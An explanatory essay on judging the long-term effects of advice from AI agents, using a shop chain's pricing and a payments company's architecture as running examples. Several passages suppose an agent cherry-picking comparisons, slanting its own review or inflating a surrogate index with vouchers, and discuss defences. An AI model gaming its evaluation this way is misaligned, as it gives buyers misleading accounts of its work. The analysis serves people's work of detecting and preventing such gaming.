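Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend this kind of calculation instead of sorting evidence into four types of test. They tried it on a study of how unequal democracies tax their economic elites, for which Fairfield had earlier used the four tests. They warn that nobody can specify the probabilities unambiguously, but they expect explicit numbers to help show where two scholars disagree. In the payments case, an engineer and a manager might agree on all the documents and disagree only on whether a badly staffed team would have sent that message.

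The method is still in dispute. In *Understanding Bayesianism*, Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021) answer critics who doubt that it is worth the effort and try to clarify, among other things, whether the explanations have to exclude each other. The payments company would face this problem too, because a poor design and a small team could both have delayed the project. It might replace the two explanations with "mostly the design" and "mostly the staffing", but the chances would then be even harder to estimate.

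### When nobody specified the alternative

All these estimates compare what happened with an assumed alternative, which may not be the one the buyer cares about. Extending the trend assumes the chain would have carried on as before. The synthetic chain reflects whatever the donors did that year, which may have included changing their own prices. If the directors would otherwise have bought a price list from a human consultant, neither method estimates how much better or worse the agent's prices were than the consultant's would have been.

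Abadie advises leaving out donors that adopted a similar measure. This will get harder as more chains take pricing advice from AI agents, and once they all do, there will be no chains left to compare with.

Process tracing can only test explanations that someone has thought of. For example, the company's bank might have changed its message format halfway through the project, which would also have required a currency field in the transfer records. The engineer's message would then be as likely as under a bad design, at 30%. If all three explanations were equally probable before the message was considered, including this one lowers the probability that the design caused the delay from 94% to 48%.

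*Process tracing with Bayesian updating* (2017), from the institute IIED, notes that process tracing can show how a cause produced an effect but can't estimate the net effect of an intervention. The payments company might therefore prove that the agent's design delayed the second currency and still not know whether the simpler design would have cost less overall. If the company had written down a forecast for the simpler design before choosing, there would at least be a record of which alternative it had in mind.

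### When rivals react

Comparisons with other companies assume that the decision did not affect those companies. But the donors most like the chain are its direct competitors, and its cheap staples may take customers from them. Suppose each donor in the table lost £1,000 a week per shop this way. Without the new prices, the synthetic chain would have reached £108,000 in year 4, the same as the real one. The estimated gain of £1,000 would then be entirely due to the donors' loss, and the chain would have gained nothing.

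If the decision moves the comparison group in the same direction as the group being studied, the method understates the effect. Brodersen and colleagues give the example of an American advertising campaign that also reaches Canada, which would make Canada a misleading control. German reunification may have harmed Austria by drawing demand and investment towards East Germany. If so, Abadie concludes, the true loss to West Germany was at least as large as his estimate.

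The analyst could use only distant donors, such as chains in other countries, but their weather, wages and food prices differ. Abadie says that removing units affected by the decision can worsen the match, although the analyst can see by how much. The analyst could also use series for a whole industry, which one company is unlikely to move much, though a chain with 200 shops in a small country might.

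Reactions also complicate process tracing. If a rival cut its fees because it heard that the payments company's second currency was late, the company might blame lost customers on the rival's fees instead of its own design. The evidence connecting the delay to the fee cut would be in the rival's files.

### When the adviser does the evaluation

An adviser who chooses the donors can largely determine the estimated effect. The chain's sales grew 8% in year 4, while donor A's grew 5.1% and donor C's grew 10%. Comparing the chain with A alone gives an estimated gain of 2.9 percentage points, and comparing it with C alone gives an estimated loss of 2 points. The adviser could easily defend either choice in a memo, for example because A's shops are similar in size or because C operates in the same towns.

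An agent can use a computer to search quickly for a flattering comparison. Ten possible control series can be combined in 1,023 ways. Brodersen and colleagues' software took less than 30 seconds to analyse a typical dataset with ten series, so an agent could try every combination in under nine hours on a single computer from 2015, and the buyer would see only the one in the report.

Abadie points out that analysts can calculate synthetic control weights without using any results from after the decision, and can publish them before those results exist. This prevents them from adjusting the weights until they like the answer. The adviser could still choose the donor pool based on how each donor was likely to perform, so somebody else should choose it.

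In process tracing, an agent that gave advice can influence both the evidence and the list of explanations. Its design notes have a likelihood ratio close to 1 if it would have given equally sensible reasons for a bad design. If it also writes the review, it could propose only weak rival explanations. Engineers who have to maintain the system would be better at suggesting serious ones.

### Comparison with a randomised experiment

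Analysts can test these methods with a randomised experiment by discarding part of its data, estimating the effect without it, and comparing the result with the experiment's. Brodersen and colleagues did this with a Google advertiser's campaign, which ran for six weeks in 95 of 190 American market areas, chosen at random within pairs that had similar sales. They combined the treated areas and analysed them as a single region.

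| Method | Extra visits | Lift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | 84,700 | 19% to 22% |
| Model using the untreated areas as controls | 88,400 | 13% to 30% |
| Model using only searches about the industry | 85,900 | 12% to 30% |

The last row is the most relevant to a buyer because it uses no untreated regions. Its estimate came within about 2% of the experiment's, but the interval was 18 points wide, so the estimate could easily have been several points off and some of the agreement was probably luck. The test also covers only one campaign, and the people who ran it had developed the method.

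The campaign also had a much larger effect than the few per cent that most business advice could be expected to produce. Brodersen and colleagues also ran the model on the untreated regions, where the campaign should have had no effect. It estimated a lift of 2%, with an interval from −6% to 10%. The model could have produced the same result if the chain's new prices had really raised sales by 2%.

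The experiment also avoided a problem that most buyers face. The model predicted what would have happened in regions chosen at random, so there was no reason to expect them to do better or worse than usual. But a shop chain that hires an agent because its sales have been falling might have recovered without any help, and a model fitted to its bad years could make that recovery look like the agent's work.

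## Setting up a comparison before the decision is carried out

A chain with falling sales can distinguish the effect of the agent's new prices from an ordinary recovery if it uses them in a randomly chosen half of its 200 shops and keeps the old prices in the rest. A recovery would raise sales in both halves, so any difference between them comes from the prices or from chance. The chain has to choose the shops before it changes the prices, because it can't make this comparison once all 200 have switched.

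### Writing down the alternative

The easiest way to prepare is to write a decision record, a page where the buyer notes the option it is turning down, the result it expects from each option, how it will measure the results and when it will check them. Many software teams already keep architecture decision records, a format that the programmer Michael Nygard proposed in 2011. His format has headings for the context of a decision and its consequences, but none for a forecast.

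Suppose the payments company writes down that it expects adding a second currency to take three months under the agent's design and five under the simpler one. If the project then takes seven months, it has taken longer than the company expected under either design. The company still can't know how long the simpler design would have taken, because the five months was also a guess. But because it recorded the simpler design as the alternative, it can't later convince itself that the alternative was a third design that would have taken a year.

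Choosing the measure in advance also matters. If the agent's prices have no effect and the chain looks at ten independent measures a year later, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant change.

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports on a return to Indian textile firms that had received free consulting years earlier. Before going back, the seven project members independently wrote down how many of the recommended practices they expected each group of factories to still be using. Their average predictions were too low for every group. The factories with full consulting had lost about 40% of their original improvement, and without the recorded predictions the team could easily have called that a disappointment.

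### Splitting one decision into many

The new prices cover 200 shops, hundreds of products and many weeks, so the chain can randomly choose which shops, products or weeks get them. If 100 shops get the new prices and 100 keep the old ones, and profit growth varies between shops by 10% as before, a one-year test can reliably detect a gain of about 4%. The agent's prices add only 2%. To detect that, the chain would have to remove three-quarters of the variance in growth. Pairing similar shops and randomly choosing one from each pair to get the new prices can remove some of it, but rarely that much.

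Shops in the same town may also take customers from each other, which would inflate the measured gain, just as customers taken from rival chains inflated it in the synthetic comparison. The chain could randomize whole towns instead, but it would have fewer units to compare. With 40 towns of five shops each, and half the variance in growth shared within a town, the smallest gain it could reliably detect is about 7%.

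If the chain randomly chose which products got the new prices, it would learn within weeks whether cheaper milk sells more milk. But this wouldn't properly test the argument for cheap staples, which is that they bring in people who then buy everything else, because those people see all the prices in the shop at once. Alternating old and new prices from month to month could also miss this effect, because shoppers may need longer than a month to notice that the chain has become cheaper.

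If the directors want the new prices everywhere within a year, they can draw lots to decide the order in which shops switch. Suppose 50 shops switch at the start of each quarter. By the end of the third quarter, the chain can compare 50 shops that have had the new prices for nine months with 50 that still have the old ones. The comparison ends when the last group switches, so it will miss any effect that takes two years to appear. Keeping 20 shops on the old prices for another year would cost about £310,000 in lost profit if the advice is worth 2%, and would save money if the advice is harmful. However, 20 shops are too few to detect a change much smaller than 7%.

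### Trials of human consultants

Economists have run trials like this on human consulting, randomly assigning whole companies. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reported a trial in India, and *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises* (Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar, 2018) reported one in Mexico. *Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade* (Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney, 2026) followed up a third trial in Colombia.

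| | India | Mexico | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 17 textile firms, 11 with full consulting | 432 small and medium firms, 150 with an offer of consulting | 159 car-parts firms, in three groups of 53 |
| Consulting | Five months in the factory | Four hours a week for a year | 500 hours for one firm, or 408 hours shared by a small group of firms |
| Comparison firms | One month of diagnosis, with recommendations | No subsidised consulting | Diagnosis, with a suggested plan |
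| Latest results | 2017 | 2014 | 2022 for profit, 2024 for survival |

In India, the consultants tried to introduce 38 standard practices, such as recording defects and analysing them daily. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. When Bloom and colleagues returned in 2017, the share of these practices in use was still about 20 percentage points higher at the firms with full consulting than at the others. Those firms also ran an estimated 51% more looms per worker than they would have without the consulting.

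Random assignment makes this very small sample of 17 firms more informative than it looks. There are 12,376 ways to choose 11 firms out of 17, so if the actual split produced a bigger gap than any other, the p-value would be below 0.0001. In a placebo test with one buyer and 16 donors, the p-value can't go below 0.059.

The Indian trial gives less evidence about advice alone, because the comparison firms also received a diagnosis and recommendations. Those firms raised their use of the practices by 12 points, compared with 38 points for the firms whose consultants stayed to help. The trial therefore mainly measured the value of that help. An AI agent that delivers a memo and stops provides something closer to what the comparison firms got.

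Firms also copied the new practices from the factories in the experiment to their other factories. By 2017 both groups had almost the same scores, 0.46 and 0.47 out of 1, so a comparison inside those firms would have found no effect. The trial avoided this problem because it randomized whole firms. A shop chain testing new working methods instead of new prices would face the same problem, since shop managers talk to each other.

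In Mexico, 70 of the 150 firms offered consulting in the draw turned it down. Bruhn and colleagues still counted them in the offered group, because the firms that accepted had been more productive to begin with. After a year, productivity was about a fifth of a standard deviation higher in the offered group than among the other firms, but the effect on profit was uncertain. In social security records for the next five years, the offered group's employment was 57% higher than expected from the comparison with the other firms.

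That last figure is weaker than it looks. It rests on 14 yearly averages, because the agency would not release data on individual firms, and the two groups did not differ significantly in any single year. In 2013 the firms with an offer averaged 16.7 employees, with a standard deviation of 90, while the other group averaged 10.0, with a standard deviation of 20. A single firm with about 850 employees could produce the larger spread, and the other 88 firms with an offer would then average about seven. The first-year results do not depend on these records.

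The Colombian trial compared consulting for small groups of firms, which cost about $10,500 per firm, with consulting for individual firms, which cost $28,950. Iacovone and colleagues found that up to a decade later, the firms in groups had about 55% higher sales and 48% higher profits than the comparison firms. The estimates for individual consulting were about half as large and not statistically different from zero or from those for group consulting. The firms in groups were more likely to survive than the firms that received individual consulting or the comparison firms. But even after a decade, it was unclear which kind of consulting was better for sales and profits. Those data come from a government survey that covered only 120 of the 159 firms.

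Some consulting fails these tests. Iacovone and colleagues mention another Colombian programme, intended to raise exports and productivity, that had no effect or a negative one. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Maximising management consulting*, the government had hoped it would help 200 firms. Bruhn and colleagues cite a trial in which one-to-one consulting harmed very small businesses at first and made no difference later. Most of the advice in India was about running a factory. The Mexican consultants' advice was closer to strategy, and in six of eight case studies they helped the owner define the firm's mission.

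Long trials also need a measure that will still be available years later. In the first Indian study, the consultants spent months extracting production data from log books. The 2017 budget paid for only two months of their time, so the team estimated labour productivity from the number of looms per worker. In Mexico, a 2014 survey had a very high non-response rate, so the researchers had to rely on social security records. A buyer who plans to check a result in eighteen months should choose a figure that its accounts or systems will record anyway.

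### Building both designs

The payments company has no other firms to compare itself with, but it can ask agents to build both the simpler design and the one it prefers. Hiring a second team of engineers to build the second version would usually have cost too much. Once both are built, the company can compare what each cost to build, how many transfers it handles per second, and how many it loses or duplicates when a test program floods it with traffic or cuts off a database halfway through a transfer.

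The engineers could also list six changes the company may need later, including the second currency, and have agents make each one to both versions. Comparing the hours and failed tests would give some idea within days of which design is easier to extend. Orlanski and colleagues could not make this comparison in their benchmark, because each agent had only its own program to work on. The agents that build the two versions should not have seen the recommendation, since knowing it might lead them to do a poorer job on the rejected design.

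One build of each design is not enough, because an agent that does the same job twice will write different code. Suppose build times for the same design have a standard deviation of 30%. The sample size formula then gives about 35 builds of each design to reliably detect a 20% difference. A company could afford that for a small prototype, but probably not for the whole system.

The company would still have to wait years to learn how each design copes with real customers, new regulations, new kinds of fraud and staff who never met its builders. It could learn some of this sooner by saving every change request as it comes in and, after eighteen months, having agents apply the same sequence of changes to the original versions of both designs. A single model would have to do all of this work, so that differences between models aren't mistaken for differences between the designs. Replaying the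 changes would show which design was cheaper to extend, but not which would have failed less often in live use. To learn that, the company would have to run and pay to maintain both systems, for instance by keeping 5% of its merchants on the simpler one.

Agents can't do the same for the advice to close twelve shops, because nobody can build a second set of customers.

### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

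When a buyer can try only one of two options, it can still ask forecasters about both. In the late 1990s the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on what will happen if an organisation makes a certain decision and get their money back if it doesn't make that decision. The chain could run one market on its profit with the new prices and another on its profit with the old ones, and use the difference to estimate the effect of the new prices.

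Comparing forecasts of what will happen if a decision is made and if it isn't can give a badly wrong estimate of the decision's effect. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) use the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A government is more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so someone who believes that masks save lives may still forecast more deaths with a mandate than without one. That honest forecast reflects both the mandate's effect and the circumstances that lead to a mandate.

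Suppose the chain will earn £170 million in a good year and £140 million in a bad one, that the two are equally likely, and that the new prices would add £3 million in either. The directors are more willing to try new prices when business is bad, so they adopt them in 80% of bad years and 20% of good ones. The best forecasts are then:

| Condition | Chance of a bad year | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
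| Directors choose the new prices | 80% | £149 million |
| Directors keep the old prices | 20% | £164 million |
| A coin picks the new prices | 50% | £158 million |
| A coin picks the old prices | 50% | £155 million |

The new prices seem to cost £15 million when the directors make the choice. If a coin toss decides instead, the forecasts differ by the true £3 million, because forecasters can't learn anything about the year from how the coin lands.

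Karger and colleagues instead ask forecasters what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately and all else stayed equal, so the forecasters don't need to consider why the government might introduce it. But if the government never introduces the policy, no result will show whose forecast was right.

### Paying for forecasts about the option not taken

Forecasters can also earn more by steering the decision. Suppose the chain pays them by a proper scoring rule, which gives an honest forecast the best expected score. The score is 1 − (result − forecast)², where the result is 1 if the chain meets its profit target and 0 if it doesn't. The chain always takes the option with the highest forecast, and can score only the forecast for that option. One forecaster believes that the agent's plan has a 60% chance of meeting the target and the old plan a 10% chance. If she reports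 both honestly, the chain takes the agent's plan and her expected score is 0.76. If she instead forecasts 5% for the agent's plan and 10% for the old one, the chain takes the old plan and her expected score is 0.91. Her false forecast doesn't lower her score, because the chain never tries the agent's plan.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats successes and failures alike, solves this problem when the buyer always takes the option with the highest forecast. In 2011 Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues showed that the buyer can restore honest incentives by giving every option some chance and dividing the score by the chance of the option it took. Suppose the chain follows the highest forecast 95% of the time and takes the other option 5% of the time. The forecaster's expected payment is then:

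0.95 × (score for the favourite ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × (score for the other ÷ 0.05)

The chances cancel, leaving the sum of the two scores. Her expected score is now 1.67 with honest forecasts and 1.37 with the lie, so she gains nothing by steering the decision.

This costs the chain money in two ways. One time in twenty it takes the option it thinks is worse, which loses an average of £150,000 per decision if the better option is worth £3 million more. When that happens, it also has to pay up to twenty times the normal score. Cutting the chance to 1% would reduce the average loss to £30,000 but raise the largest payment to a hundred times the normal score. Chen and colleagues showed that such markets can't avoid this trade-off.

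Small effects also give forecasters little reason to work hard. In the pricing example, a forecaster who knows about the £3 million gain has an expected squared error only about 4% lower than one who assumes no effect, because nearly all the error comes from not knowing whether the year will be good. The better-informed forecaster would wait a year to be paid for that small advantage, and longer if the forecast were about the payments architecture.

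The method suits price changes, which a chain makes often and can reverse if the random draw leads to a bad result. Few directors would accept a 5% chance of closing twelve shops against their own judgment, although decisions like that are the hardest to evaluate afterwards.

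## Early indicators used in place of late outcomes

A comparison set up in advance shows what difference a decision made, but the buyer still has to wait for the late results. The usual way to shorten the wait is to use an early measure in place of the late outcome, which statisticians call a *surrogate*. Suppose the shop chain redesigns its home delivery service on an agent's advice and tries the new version on a random half of its customers. It wants to know how much revenue each customer brings in over two years, but after three months it can see how many are still ordering.

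### When an early measure can replace the outcome

The biostatistician Ross Prentice set a standard for surrogates in medical trials in 1989. By his definition, which *Informed decision‐making* quotes, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. For this to hold, the surrogate has to capture everything the treatment does to the outcome. Once the chain knows a customer's early measures, learning which version of the service the customer had should tell it nothing more about later revenue. If Y is the late outcome, S the surrogate and W the treatment, the condition is:

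P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

The surrogate must also predict the outcome, but prediction alone isn't enough. Smaller school classes may raise pupils' later earnings partly by improving social skills, which test scores don't measure. Pupils with equal scores would then earn different amounts depending on class size, so test scores would fail Prentice's condition even though they predict earnings well. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

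A buyer also can't check the condition when it most needs to, before the outcome is known. It needs data on the outcome to test whether the treatment helps predict that outcome once the early indicator is known.

### The surrogate index

Several early measures together can capture more of an effect than any one of them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them by how well they predict the late outcome in older data. The chain would start with customers who joined more than two years ago, and fit a regression to their records:

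two-year revenue = 200 + 500 × retention + 3 × early spend

Retention is 1 for a customer who is still ordering after three months and 0 for one who has stopped. Early spend is the number of pounds the customer spent in the first month. The chain then uses the formula to predict revenue for every customer in the new trial and compares the average prediction in the two halves.

| | Old service | New service | Contribution to the gain |
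|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 0.60 | 0.62 | 500 × 0.02 = £10 |
| Early spend | £50 | £52 | 3 × £2 = £6 |
| Predicted two-year revenue | £650 | £666 | £16 |

The older customers don't need to have taken part in any trial. The £16 is right only under three assumptions. The trial must compare like with like, which random assignment ensures. The early measures must satisfy Prentice's condition. And they must have the same relationship to late revenue among the new customers as among the older ones, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. If a customer who stays is now worth £300 more instead of £500, the gain is £12, so the estimate is off by £4. The error is small because the redesign barely changed retention. If the change in retention were ten times larger, the error would be £40.

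Old data can also mislead when an unmeasured factor affects both the early and the late measure. People with plenty of free time may order often in the first month and for years afterwards, so persuading busy people to order more in the first month might have no lasting effect. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to cases with such factors.

Now suppose the redesign includes a delivery pass that is cheap for twelve months and then goes up in price. The cheap year improves retention and early spend, so the index predicts a gain of £16 per customer. The older customers never faced such a price rise, so their records contain no evidence of its effect. If the average customer brings in £300 in the second year and the price rise drives away enough customers to cut that by 10%, the chain loses £30 per customer, which turns the predicted gain into a loss of £14.

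### A job-training programme in California

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a programme whose late results were already known. In the late 1980s, researchers in Riverside, California, randomly assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to a job-assistance programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues fitted the index without Riverside's late results, using data on 13,725 people in three other places in California. They then asked how many quarters of early data they would have needed to estimate the 6.4-point increase.

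| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

The programme's effect was largest early on and then faded, so assuming that the early effect would last would have led to overestimates for more than six years. The index accounted for the fading because it was fitted to data from the other places on how strongly early employment predicts later outcomes. With six quarters of data, it also estimated a quarterly earnings gain of $239, close to the true gain of $249. Its standard error for employment was about half that of the nine-year experiment, although the paper's abstract reports a 35% reduction.

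But Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they already knew the long-term effect. With one quarter of data, the index gave an estimate of 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.3, which was precise but far too low. The comparability assumption also failed its test, since late employment in Riverside still differed from the other places by about 1.1 points after allowing for the six quarters of early data, more than chance would explain. Without Prentice's condition, the same data would have been compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

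Surrogate estimates also tended to err in one direction across nine long-running trials in development economics. On average, they were 0.05 standard deviations below the actual late effects, probably because the early measures missed some of the ways the programmes worked.

### Two hundred tests at Netflix

Companies that run many online tests can check an indicator far more often. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied 1,098 versions of its recommendation software that Netflix had tested for at least 63 days, to see whether an index using only the first 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions.

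They report that the two methods reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 79% of the versions showed no significant effect after 63 days. A rule that always answered "no effect" would therefore have agreed 79% of the time. The 95% may also be slightly high, because the index found no significant effect in 86.5% of cases, and that 7.5-point difference limits agreement to 92.5%.

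Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the 14-day index, 79% also showed a significant gain after 63 days, and none showed significant harm. The index missed 35% of the significant 63-day gains. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up for these misses, while two-week tests could allow up to four times as many tests.

Netflix had an easy version of the problem because its early measure was the late measure taken sooner, and the 63-day average included the first 14 days. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) covers a period closer to the payments company's. After the first month of data, its index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. But choosing whom to target by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy.

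Reversals are rare on other platforms too. Sigerson and colleagues report that Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a significant effect had changed sign. Effect sizes are less stable. Adding badges to Pinterest's app raised daily use by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. The effects of changing the number of adverts on Pandora, a music service, more than doubled between two months and a year. Besides changes to content quality, the exceptions are mostly in pricing and in games that charge players aggressively. The delivery pass is a pricing change, so the chain should trust its £16 figure less than Netflix trusts a two-week test of recommendations.

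### Heart drugs that improved the indicator

An indicator can improve while the outcome gets much worse. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also prevent deaths. It randomly assigned 1,498 patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress to one of the drugs or a placebo.

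Journal Watch reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, but 43 patients taking them died that way, compared with 16 on placebo. The organisers stopped this part of the trial early.

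Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) give a biological explanation for this in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. Flecainide slows the electrical signal through the heart, which can set off dangerous rhythms in tissue that is short of blood. Like the price rise in month twelve, this was a second route to the outcome, and the count of extra beats did not capture it. Two patients with the same number of extra beats faced different risks if only one of them was taking the drug, so Prentice's condition failed.

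Karakasis and colleagues also think doctors have applied the result too widely. Most of the patients had had their heart attack within the previous 30 days, and observational studies suggest that flecainide may be safer in carefully selected patients with stable heart disease. An indicator may work in one group of patients and fail in another.

Blood pressure has worked better as a surrogate. Randomised trials have shown that lowering high blood pressure reduces heart attacks and strokes, so Ellenberg (1993) wrote in *Surrogate endpoints* that a new blood pressure drug only has to lower blood pressure in its trials. Those trials changed blood pressure and measured what followed, whereas the case for suppressing extra heartbeats had rested on a correlation. Even so, a drug can lower blood pressure and do harm in some other way. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical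 care studies* describes a treatment for severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that brought more patients out of shock within 72 hours but raised the death rate.

### When the agent works towards the indicator

Nobody in CAST was trying to reduce patients' extra heartbeats at the expense of their health. An AI agent that knows how its buyer will judge it may raise its score at the expense of the outcome the buyer wants, even without intending to deceive, because it was instructed to raise that score.

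If the chain tells its agent to maximise the index, the agent might send every new customer a voucher for an order in month three. If retention then rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the index predicts £50 more revenue per customer. But if the extra customers each place one £40 order and never return, real revenue rises by only £4 per customer. The weight of £500 was correct for the older customers, who were still ordering in month three because they liked the service. Once customers have a voucher, an order in month three may no longer show that they like it. Sigerson and colleagues give a similar example, in which a company finds that people who are active on day 7 are often active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days.

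This is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) separates cases by what happens as optimisation of the measure gets stronger. In the weak form, the measure stops being correlated with the goal, so optimising it further achieves nothing, while in the strong form, optimising it further harms the goal. The voucher is close to the weak form, and the delivery pass, which raises the index by £16 while losing £14, resembles the strong one.

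An agent also finds such changes sooner than a person would because it tries more things. Suppose one idea in a hundred raises the index a lot without helping the chain. An analyst who tries ten ideas has about a 10% chance of finding one. An agent that tries 200 has an 87% chance, and because it keeps whatever scores highest, it will probably choose that idea. The winner's curse arises in a similar way, but repeating the test on new customers exposes it. Repeating the voucher test would not help, because vouchers really do raise retention.

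An indicator's good record on changes that nobody designed to raise it is weak evidence that it will stay reliable when an agent is trying to raise it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws the same conclusion about stand-in measures in general and recommends validating them under the pressures they will face in use. For the chain, that means checking late revenue in trials where the agent knew about the index.

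### Defences against gaming

The chain could keep its formula secret, as schools do with test questions to limit teaching to the test, but an agent that gets its scores back can work the formula out. The formula contains three numbers, so an agent that sees the early measures and the index for three suitably different groups of customers can solve for all of them. Returning only a yes or no for each change would slow the agent down, but it would also give the agent less to learn from.

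Changing the indicators makes it harder for an agent to guess which ones will be used. Suppose the chain collects ten early measures and draws three at random after the agent has delivered its work. If the agent had inflated five of the ten, there would be a one in twelve chance that all three came from those five. The chain would find it somewhat harder to compare results from one quarter to the next. It would also need ten measures that all predict late revenue reasonably well, and few buyers have that many.

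Using several indicators helps if a trick that raises one leaves another unchanged. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advert that attracts clicks but no real interest. Clicks alone would make it look successful, but time spent on the seller's website would probably reveal the problem. The chain could add the share of customers who order without a voucher. But each added measure makes the index harder to explain. Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop where experts generally preferred simple indicators because managers want to know why a number changed.

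None of these defences shows whether an indicator still works. To check that, the chain has to keep some trials running until the late results arrive. It can then refit late revenue to the early measures, adding a term for which service each customer had. In the delivery pass example, that term would be about −£30 instead of zero. If two-year revenue varies between customers with a standard deviation of £400, about 2,800 customers in each group would usually be enough to detect it.

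The chain should choose at random which trials to continue. Companies tend to stop tests with very large effects early, especially very bad ones, so the tests that happen to run long make the indicator look more reliable than it is. The check also applies only to decisions similar to those in the trials. Sigerson and colleagues warn that an indicator learned from changes to notifications can badly mispredict the effects of changes to ranking. Before Netflix introduced a new indicator for its recommendation tests, it checked the indicator on 123 past tests that resembled the ones it planned to run, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*.

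These late checks are useful even if the chain replaces the agent before the two years end, because they help the chain judge the next agent by the same indicator. The chain has to repeat the checks, though, because a more capable agent may find new ways to raise the indicator.

### Indicators for the payments architecture

The payments company cares about how many hours each change will take and how often the system will fail over several years. To build an index for these outcomes, it would need early and late measurements from many similar systems. If it had only a dozen older systems, it could check one indicator at most, and the correlation between that indicator and later maintenance costs would have to be about 0.58 or more to be statistically significant. Even a significant correlation wouldn't show that improving the indicator lowers costs. The company can use indicators to decide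 where to look more closely, but not to predict how much maintenance will cost.

| Early indicator | Available after | What supports it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours and failed tests when other agents make six changes that the designing agent didn't know about | Days | It is a small version of the late outcome | The company may pick the wrong six changes |
| Transfers lost or doubled when a test program cuts off a database | Days | It shows directly a failure that would matter in live use | It covers only the faults somebody thought of |
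| Engineers' hours per real change in the first three months | Three months | Early readings of the same measure worked at Netflix | Engineers are slow in a system they don't know |
| Number of components that a typical change affects | Weeks | Mostly reasoning: wider changes need more work and testing | An agent can lower it by merging components |
| Complexity scores | Minutes | Hao He and colleagues linked higher complexity to slower later work | Agents told to write cleaner code scored better and failed more tests |

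The six undisclosed changes are probably the best of these, because the company would be measuring work it will have to pay for. They also combine two of the defences, because the designing agent can't prepare for changes it hasn't seen, and to do well on all six it would have to make the whole system easier to extend. Complexity scores take the least effort to collect and are the easiest for an agent to improve without helping the company.

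Early readings of hours per change may be less reliable than the Netflix result suggests. Sigerson and colleagues report that early readings of a measure can predict poorly when a product is new or when the outcome is a rare event. A payments system in its first months is new, and serious losses of transfers should be rare, so three months without an incident would be weak evidence about the next three years.

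The timing of the measurements matters as much as the choice of indicators. If an early test shows that the six changes take twice as long in the agent's design as in a simpler one, the company can still switch before many customers' transfers are stored in the new format. It should also save the values of all five indicators, because the second-currency project in month eighteen will be the first chance to see which of them gave a useful warning.

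## Scoring judgments against other judgments

The advice to close twelve shops has few early indicators, because customers won't react until the shops close. On the day the advice is delivered, the chain could pay several reviewers to say whether the plan is good, but without results it can't tell who read the plan carefully and who wrote whatever seemed safe. *Peer prediction* methods pay each reviewer according to how well their report helps to predict another reviewer's report, which requires no ground truth.

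### Paying for what a report predicts

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed the method for cases where no objective result exists, where other people can't see it, or where it comes too late to motivate the people giving the ratings. Suppose Ann and Ben read the closure plan separately, and each reports "good" or "bad". Reviewers call 60% of such plans good. When one reviewer finds a plan good, the chance that the other does too is 80%, and when one finds it bad, the chance that the other finds it good is 30%. Ann's score is:

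score = ln(chance of Ben's report, given Ann's report ÷ chance of Ben's report beforehand)

| | Ben reports "good" | Ben reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Ann reports "good" | ln(0.8 ÷ 0.6) = 0.288 | ln(0.2 ÷ 0.4) = −0.693 |
| Ann reports "bad" | ln(0.3 ÷ 0.6) = −0.693 | ln(0.7 ÷ 0.4) = 0.560 |

If Ann and Ben are both honest, they both call 48% of plans good and 28% bad, and they disagree about the rest. The average score is 0.128 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. If Ann thinks a plan is bad and expects Ben to be honest, saying so gives her an average score of 0.184, and saying "good" gives her −0.399. Miller and colleagues don't divide by the earlier chance, but Ann can't influence that chance, so her incentive is the same.

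Paying raters to agree can reward lying. In an example from Miller and colleagues, 65% of raters have a good experience with a product. A rater who has a bad one still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next rater's will be good, so if she is paid for agreeing, she does better by claiming that hers was good too. Under the scoring rule Miller and colleagues propose, her expected score is higher if she is honest (−0.69) than if she lies (−0.75).

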